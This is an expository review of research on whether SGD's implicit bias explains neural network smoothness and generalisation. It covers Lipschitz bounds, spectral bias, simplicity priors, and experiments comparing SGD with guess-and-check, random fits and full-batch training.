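A function's *Lipschitz constant* is its steepest slope anywhere. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) computes bounds instead. The lower bound is the steepest slope found among the training inputs, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors.

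The lower bound on a network's steepest slope is usually more informative than the upper bound. For a small classifier with two inputs, the bounds were 136 and 389, and a search over a million points found a steepest slope of 144. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Khromov and Singh found that slopes grow during training. In fully connected networks trained on a small synthetic data set with 40 numbers per example, the steepest slope at the training inputs grew 63-fold from start to end in a network 256 neurons wide and 40-fold in one 65,536 neurons wide. They saw similar growth with squared error, so it probably isn't due only to a classifier's ability to keep lowering cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights. Slopes also grew in a ResNet50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Late in training, the ResNet50's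 steepest measured slope rose roughly with the square root of the number of epochs, despite weight decay.

SGD thus starts with a nearly flat function and makes it steeper as it fits the data, rather than smoothing a rough one. If the final function is smooth, one reason may be that training stopped making it steeper early on.

The width of the network has a large effect on where this process ends. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the steepest slope at the training images, here for one random seed:

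| Network width (channels) | Steepest slope at the training images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The slope rises and then falls as the network gets wider. Test error follows a similar pattern in *double descent*, peaking when a network is just large enough to fit its training set and falling again as the network grows further. Khromov and Singh trained every width with SGD, so SGD alone can't explain a sevenfold difference in slope between widths.

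Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern independently. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets at up to 64 widths, with up to 20% of the labels random and without weight decay or batch normalisation. They averaged the slope over the training images instead of taking the steepest. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, the smallest width that could fit every training image was 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets, and the average slope peaked near those widths. It also peaked in vision transformers on CIFAR-10. In transformers trained to translate, they measured the slope of the loss instead of the outputs, and it peaked in the same way.

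They propose that wide networks fit the data sooner and so move less from their nearly flat starting point. In most layers, the distance from the starting weights did peak at the same widths as the slope. But this is again a correlation across widths, and steep functions could as easily cause the large distance as result from it. Ma and Ying's limit explains little here. Going from width 16 to width 64 multiplies the number of weights p by almost 16, which raises the limit 2p/η by the same factor, while the measured slope falls.

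A low slope can also mean that a network has failed to learn. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. For a network of a given size, slopes rose with the share of shuffled labels up to a point and then fell. They suggest that a network that can no longer memorise the shuffled labels moves towards a constant output, which has zero slope but is useless for prediction.

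### Slope and accuracy

The largest survey of slopes is *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak et al., 2018). For the main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with random combinations of width, depth, activation, optimiser, step size, batch size and starting weights. They compared only networks that had reached 100% training accuracy (at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100), so poor fit could not explain poor generalisation. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

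They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Slopes were lower with true labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without it, with ReLU than with an activation that flattens out at both ends, and with mini-batches than with full-batch training.

The comparison of mini-batch and full-batch training bears directly on SGD, but it changed several things at once. The full-batch runs used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, for at most 2,684 iterations, whereas the mini-batch runs took up to 524,288 steps. Novak and colleagues also counted the kinks the function crosses along a path close to the data, and this count followed generalisation in the other three comparisons but not in this one. The count doesn't measure bending, because a tiny kink counts as much as a large one. Still, Novak and colleagues found that mini-batches lowered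 the slope but did not clearly reduce the number of kinks, whereas Volhejn and Lampert's results favour bending over slope.

Studies also differ in which slope they measure. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the class probabilities because the Jacobian of the scores predicted test accuracy less well. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the scores. If that difference has a slope of 1, the probability has a slope of 0.09 where p = 0.9 and 0.001 where p = 0.999. A more confident network therefore looks smoother by this measure even if its scores are just as steep. Some misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, as one would expect if the network was confidently wrong about them.

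A network can be much smoother near its training examples than elsewhere, and an average over the data doesn't show this. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured its slope along an ellipse through three training images. The slope dropped sharply near each image. It stayed roughly constant along random ellipses far from the data.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that changes that improved image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied more rapidly overall but more slowly near the examples of each class. If this is right, the question of whether a trained network is smooth will often have no useful answer unless it specifies where.

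### Low frequencies first

Another way to describe smoothness is to split a function into waves. The wave sin(2πkz) goes up and down k times between z = 0 and z = 1. Its average steepness is 4k and its total bending is 8πk², so a wave with frequency 50 is 10 times as steep as one with frequency 5 and bends 100 times as much. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018), networks learned the low-frequency waves first, a tendency now called *spectral bias*.

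In the main experiment, a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons learned to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 equally spaced points. It learned the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one, although fitting a wave with a larger amplitude reduces the loss more.

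High-frequency noise in the labels also did little harm early in training. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave of chosen frequency to the targets for MNIST digits and tested the network against the clean targets. With a high-frequency wave, the test loss dipped early, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wave, and then rose again. With a low-frequency wave, the network learned the noise along with the digits.

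A network that learns low frequencies first can still end with a function that isn't smooth, because with enough training it can fit all ten waves. The order affects the result when training stops early or when two functions fit the data equally well. For example, at points 1/200 apart, waves with frequencies 5 and 205 take the same values. A network that learns the slow wave first has no error left for training to reduce by adding the fast one.

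The experiment with ten waves used full-batch gradient descent, so SGD's noise isn't needed for any of this. A partial explanation for very wide networks doesn't involve noise either. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes how a kernel governs the training of such networks, which learn patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and those with small ones slowly. For some architectures, low-frequency patterns have the large eigenvalues. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a pattern by 1 − ηµ, where µ is its eigenvalue. With η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its starting value if µ = 1, but only to 95% if µ = 0.01. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so a wave of frequency 50 would take 100 times as long as one of frequency 5.

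According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), spectral bias appears not only with gradient descent but also with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton optimisers. The bias is a problem for networks that solve physical equations, because they often need to learn slowly and rapidly varying patterns together.

### Simple classifiers first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked a similar question about classifiers without using any measure of smoothness. They compared a network's predictions F with those of a linear classifier L and the true labels Y. Their measure is

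µ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where I(F; Y) is how much the network's predictions reveal about the labels, and I(F; Y | L) is how much they still reveal to someone who already knows the linear classifier's predictions. If µ equals I(F; Y), the linear classifier accounts for everything the network has learned.

They trained networks with plain SGD, small steps and no regularisation, and paused training each network once it was as accurate as the best linear classifier. For comparison, the last column shows the share that a random classifier of the same accuracy would account for.

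| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share due to a linear classifier | Share due to a random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 74% | 27% |

The paper's main text gives the figures 80% and 31% for the first-or-last-five task, but its appendix gives them for animals and objects. On MNIST, a random classifier would account for about two thirds as much as the linear one, so the evidence is stronger on the other tasks. Later in training, the networks learned more while keeping what they shared with the linear classifier.

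The same held to a lesser extent for non-linear classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on the first-or-last-five task and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. At the corresponding moments, the smaller networks accounted for 68%, 72% and 72% of what the ResNet had learned, while random classifiers accounted for 20%, 31% and 40%.

A linear classifier can match a network's predictions on typical data even when the network's function is not nearly linear or smooth. In one of Nakkiran and colleagues' simulations, the labels followed a linear rule, except for some that were wrong. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier matched the network's predictions well, but the network's boundary was very crooked outside the training data.

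### What else could make the functions smooth

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the gradual increase in complexity to SGD, provided that it starts from suitable weights. Their own simulation shows how much the starting weights matter. They prepared two networks with 88% accuracy on the training data, one by running 100 steps of SGD from random weights and the other by fitting the data together with extra randomly labelled points. When they continued training the second network, SGD fitted the rest of the training set but didn't improve accuracy on new data or return the network to a simple function.

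Some differences in smoothness exist before training. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that the sensitivity of a network's outputs to small random changes in the input, measured before training, predicts its test loss. This held for both fully connected and convolutional networks. Because the link appears before training, architecture and starting weights must account for part of it. The activation function matters too. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) argues that spectral bias depends on it.

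Finding that a trained network is smooth therefore doesn't show what made it smooth. Measuring what SGD contributes requires replacing it and keeping everything else the same.

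## Experiments that replace SGD with something else

If networks that fit the data without SGD predict as well as those trained with it, SGD's implicit bias can't be the reason they generalise. If they predict worse, the training method matters, but the comparison may not show which part of it is responsible, because SGD differs from most substitutes in its noise, its use of gradients and its starting weights.

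The most drastic substitute for SGD is *guess and check*, which draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with a positive label. Guess and check keeps the draws with w₁ > 0. At the input (1, 0.5), 85% of these draws also give a positive output, because the two inputs are only 27 degrees apart and a random boundary through the origin seldom falls between them. At (0, 1), only half of them do. The model therefore tends to give nearby inputs the same label even when no training algorithm has adjusted its weights.

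The *volume* of a set of weight settings is the probability that a random draw lands in it. According to the *volume hypothesis*, the settings that generalise well make up most of the volume of all settings that fit the training data, so almost any way of finding a fit will find a good one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the hypothesis concerns the total volume of the good settings, so each good minimum can be small if there are many of them. Measuring the sharpness of single minima therefore doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds.

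### The functions that random weights produce

Guess and check can return only functions that random weights produce, so its results depend on the prior over functions that those weights induce. For very wide networks, this prior is a Gaussian process. For small problems, researchers can measure it by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this for functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of them. They drew the weights of a network with ten layers of 40 neurons 100 million times. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact the probabilities differed enormously, and they fell roughly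 exponentially with the function's complexity K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

To measure K, they wrote the function's outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that compress well. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2019 for ReLU networks, where the choice of weight distribution made little difference.

The constant a matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows about as fast as 2^K. If a = 1, this growth cancels the fall in each function's probability, and random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. If a = 0.8, the total probability of all functions with complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions with K = 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with K = 50.

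In networks with tanh activations, a wider spread of the random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues used this to vary the prior while keeping the architecture and training algorithm the same. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose weights started with a standard deviation of 8 generalised much worse than those with a standard deviation of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

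Even with the wider weights, the prior made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak, and SGD didn't compensate for it. Changing the starting weights also changes the training path, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the prior. But a Bayesian calculation based on the measured prior reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned, which is good evidence that the prior explains much of the difference.

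The chance of a random fit also bounds the error of the networks that guess and check finds. Mingard and colleagues use a result that, for m training examples, limits the error roughly to

ln(1/P(S)) / m

where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the training set S. If one draw in a million fits 100 examples, the bound is about 14%. If fits are as rare as they would be with coin tosses, one in 2¹⁰⁰, the bound is 69%, which is useless for a task with two classes.

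### Compressible functions need not be smooth

"Simple" here means compressible, which is not the same as smooth. The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Its description is short, but changing any single input changes the output, so no function of binary inputs varies more abruptly. Conversely, a line with a hundred tiny kinks in random places hardly bends, but an exact description has to list every kink.

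Parity also shows that measures of simplicity can disagree. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to logical formulas made of "and" conditions joined by "or". A function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, which determines the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it. Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this bias. The representation cost therefore measures logical simplicity in this model, whereas it measures bending in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Parity can be described in one sentence, but with seven inputs it needs 64 "and" conditions, so it is complex by this measure. Mingard discusses it as a case in which networks generalise badly.

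### How often SGD finds each function

The prior can explain what SGD learns only if SGD finds each function about as often as guess and check would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this on two-class tasks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* For each setting they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one at the first pass through the data with no training errors, and recorded the labels it gave a test set. They treated networks that gave the same test labels as the same function, and counted how often each function appeared.

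They estimated those probabilities with the Gaussian-process approximation for wide networks, because drawing random weights until some fit the training data would have taken far too long. Among functions that fit the data, the estimates varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found functions from the small set with high estimated probability, most of which had low error. Within that set, a function's estimated probability correlated closely with the probability that SGD found it. These results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on images, film reviews and radar data, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD.

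Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias", but accept that smaller differences remain. For example, changing the batch size shifted the distribution of functions that Adam found, although changing the learning rate could compensate. Their experiments also stop training at the first perfect fit, so they don't measure the effects of training for longer.

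The greatest weakness of this argument is that it assumes wide networks, whose hidden layers barely change during training. Mingard's 2025 thesis returns to the 2021 paper's question of whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler. It proposes that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down once networks learn new features.

### The dispute over guess and check

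Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) after running guess and check on real images. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gave earlier evidence for it. In that paper, an image classifier trained with any of 13 optimisers, two of which used no gradients, generalised far better than a linear model.

Chiang and colleagues fitted a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights to between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to fit all the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the randomly drawn networks that fit the training images did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

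Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with a similar training loss, which they computed after rescaling each layer to a standard size. Without this matching, SGD would have done much better, because most random fits had a high loss. They also tried two gradient-free search methods on more images and more classes, with similar accuracy, but noted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that starts from its best setting so far doesn't draw weights at random.

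Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are large enough to make the network's outputs large, so once every training image is on the right side of the boundary, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. SGD therefore stopped early, at networks whose boundary ran close to the training images.

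Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

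They then ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. Weights that generalise as well as SGD's therefore fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training images, at least with so few images.

The limit of 32 images is serious, and it comes from the method. A classifier that labelled images by tossing coins would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further image would double the number of tries needed.

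### Counting solutions in binary networks

Results with more data have been more favourable to the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of settings with each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the settings that filled the most volume at a low training loss generally did better than those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a still larger advantage in networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, where gradient-based optimisers became trapped at solutions that didn't generalise.

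Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sides had used different amounts of data, and studied the range between them. They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. Their base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. For each number A of correctly labelled training images and each test accuracy Q, they estimated the number of settings g(A, Q) with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

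1. Start from some setting of the weights, with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and compute the new pair (A′, Q′) on the full training and test sets.
3. Keep the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at 2.718, and count a visit to that pair.
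5. When all pairs have had nearly the same number of visits, reset the counts, replace f by its square root and go back to step 2. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

The rule in step 3 steers the search away from common pairs. If the estimate for the new pair is 7.4 times the estimate for the current one, the algorithm keeps the change only 14% of the time. Without this rule, the search would almost never reach the rare settings that fit every training image. Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a 10-point window, and ran several searches in parallel. The longest run took 645 hours.

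Most weight settings that fit all the training images have nearly the same test accuracy, so a setting picked at random from them (a random fit) would almost certainly have about that accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of the same networks trained with a version of Adam for binary weights, using either all the data at each step (GD) or a tenth to a sixth of it (SGD). The table gives the test accuracies for the base model, in per cent. Its last column is the error of a random fit divided by the error of GD.

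| Data set | Training images | Random fit | GD | SGD | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 1.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 1.4 |

On MNIST, GD's lead over a random fit shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues think this resolves the dispute, since it suggests to them that the optimiser's bias is decisive when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

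GD's lead narrowed with more data but was still between 5 and 14 points with 600 images, in all three architectures and on both data sets. In a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points with 30 images to 8.3 with 300, then rose to 12.6. On MNIST, a random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure the advantage of gradient training grew with more data. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell. Six hundred images are also too few to predict what happens with tens of thousands, and binary weights are a special case, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

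They also doubt that volume is a good explanation. Whether a setting generalises well depends on the test data, so the claim that good settings fill most of the volume is not only about the network and its training set. They regard the large volume of good settings as a consequence of the prior's bias towards simple functions, which can be measured without test data.

### Why accuracy can't stand in for smoothness

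These experiments mostly compare test accuracy, and two functions with the same accuracy can differ greatly in smoothness. For example, the line f(x) = x and the sudden jump between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, which a slope penalty at the training inputs can favour, both cross 0.5 at x = 0.5. If outputs above 0.5 mean one class and outputs below it the other, the two functions classify every input identically. Mingard and colleagues' 2021 method identifies a function by its test labels, so it would treat them as the same function. SGD could therefore have found smoother functions than random fits did, even if their accuracy were identical.

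Peleg and Hein come closest to testing smoothness. They divided the difference between the two class scores by its steepest slope. If that difference is 2 at some image and the slope is never more than 4, the class boundary must be at least 0.5 away. They couldn't compute the steepest slope exactly, so they estimated it from the training and test images. As networks got wider, this ratio improved strongly for SGD but only slightly for guess and check. SGD's accuracy also rose, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

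This suggests that SGD favours functions with shallow slopes relative to the size of their outputs, and that the architecture alone doesn't produce the same preference. However, the experiments measured only how steep the functions are, not how much they bend, and they used networks trained on very few images.

### Width, depth and theorems about random fits

Greater width helped random fits in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, made little difference in Peleg and Hein's, and usually helped a little in Pakman and colleagues'. Greater depth made random fits worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments and had mixed effects in the binary networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) looked for a setting simple enough to prove how width and depth affect random fits.

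One set of experiments used matrix factorisation, in which a model learns an unknown low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, W = W₂W₁, sometimes with an activation function in between. For example, suppose measurements of a 2 × 2 matrix show that the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom-left entry is 2. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 4.

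With a hidden width of 1, every product W₂W₁ has rank one, so any exact fit gives the right answer. With a very large width, the entries of a random product behave like independent normal variables, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. If the fourth has variance 1, a random fit comes within 0.5 of the correct value about 0.02% of the time.

Alexander and colleagues prove this in general for activations that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), which include tanh and no activation. As the width grows, the networks found by guess and check become no better than a single network drawn at random without using the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small steps and tiny starting weights recovers the matrix at any width, if the network has two layers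 and no activation and the measurements are suitable. So gradient descent is provably better than guess and check in this setting.

The result reverses with depth, because multiplying many random matrices exaggerates the difference between the directions they stretch most and least, so the product approaches rank one. If the true matrix has rank one, there is no activation, and the weights are normalised so that the product keeps a fixed size, the probability that guess and check generalises well approaches 1 as layers are added. In experiments with five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, random fits got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with a leaky ReLU.

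The width theorem sets how closely the network must fit the data before letting the width grow. Alexander and colleagues point out that a stricter requirement at each width might make guess and check work. Their result also relies on the target having low rank, which suits the bias of gradient descent.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a result in favour of random fits. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that some setting of the network's weights computes the true function exactly. Then almost every exact fit is correct everywhere once the number of examples reaches

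(dimension of weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

For the model f(x) = a·w·x with a true slope of 2, weight space has two dimensions and the correct weights form the one-dimensional curve aw = 2, so two examples are enough. Redundant weights increase both dimensions, and most of the increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the true function comes from a network with ten inputs and five hidden neurons, and we fit it with a network of 1,000 hidden neurons. The larger network has 12,001 weights and biases, but the theorem requires only 1,057 examples.

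For networks without activation functions, Yoshida and colleagues' limit doesn't depend on the size of the fitted network. But the limit is always higher than d + 1, the number of unknowns in a linear function of d inputs. When the number of noiseless examples reaches the limit, they have already determined the function, so every method that fits them will find it. Alexander and colleagues' theorem concerns the harder case, in which many functions still fit the examples.

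The general theorem also requires smooth activations such as tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU. Yoshida and colleagues tested their limit on MNIST by training 2,000 LeNets with Adam, because guess and check would have taken too long. Adam has its own bias, so this is weak evidence about random fits. However, they report largely consistent results with a search method that doesn't use gradients.

### Full-batch training

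Replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent (GD) removes only the batch noise, so the comparison is easier to interpret than one with guess and check. In Pakman and colleagues' table, which covers three architectures, two data sets and three training set sizes, GD was more accurate than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons, by about three points on average over all 18. Batch noise therefore doesn't explain why gradient training beat random fits. However, both methods used the same step size, and the best step size usually depends on the batch size, so the experiment doesn't show that noise is harmful in general.

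For ordinary networks, the best-known result is from 2022. Geiping and colleagues, as reported by both Pakman and colleagues and Peleg and Hein, found that gradient descent without any randomness could perform about as well as SGD once they added explicit regularisation. SGD's noise is therefore not essential, but because the explicit penalty was needed to match SGD, the result is compatible with the claim that noise acts as a regulariser. Smith and colleagues recovered much of the benefit of large steps with an explicit penalty on the batch gradients, which supports the same reading.
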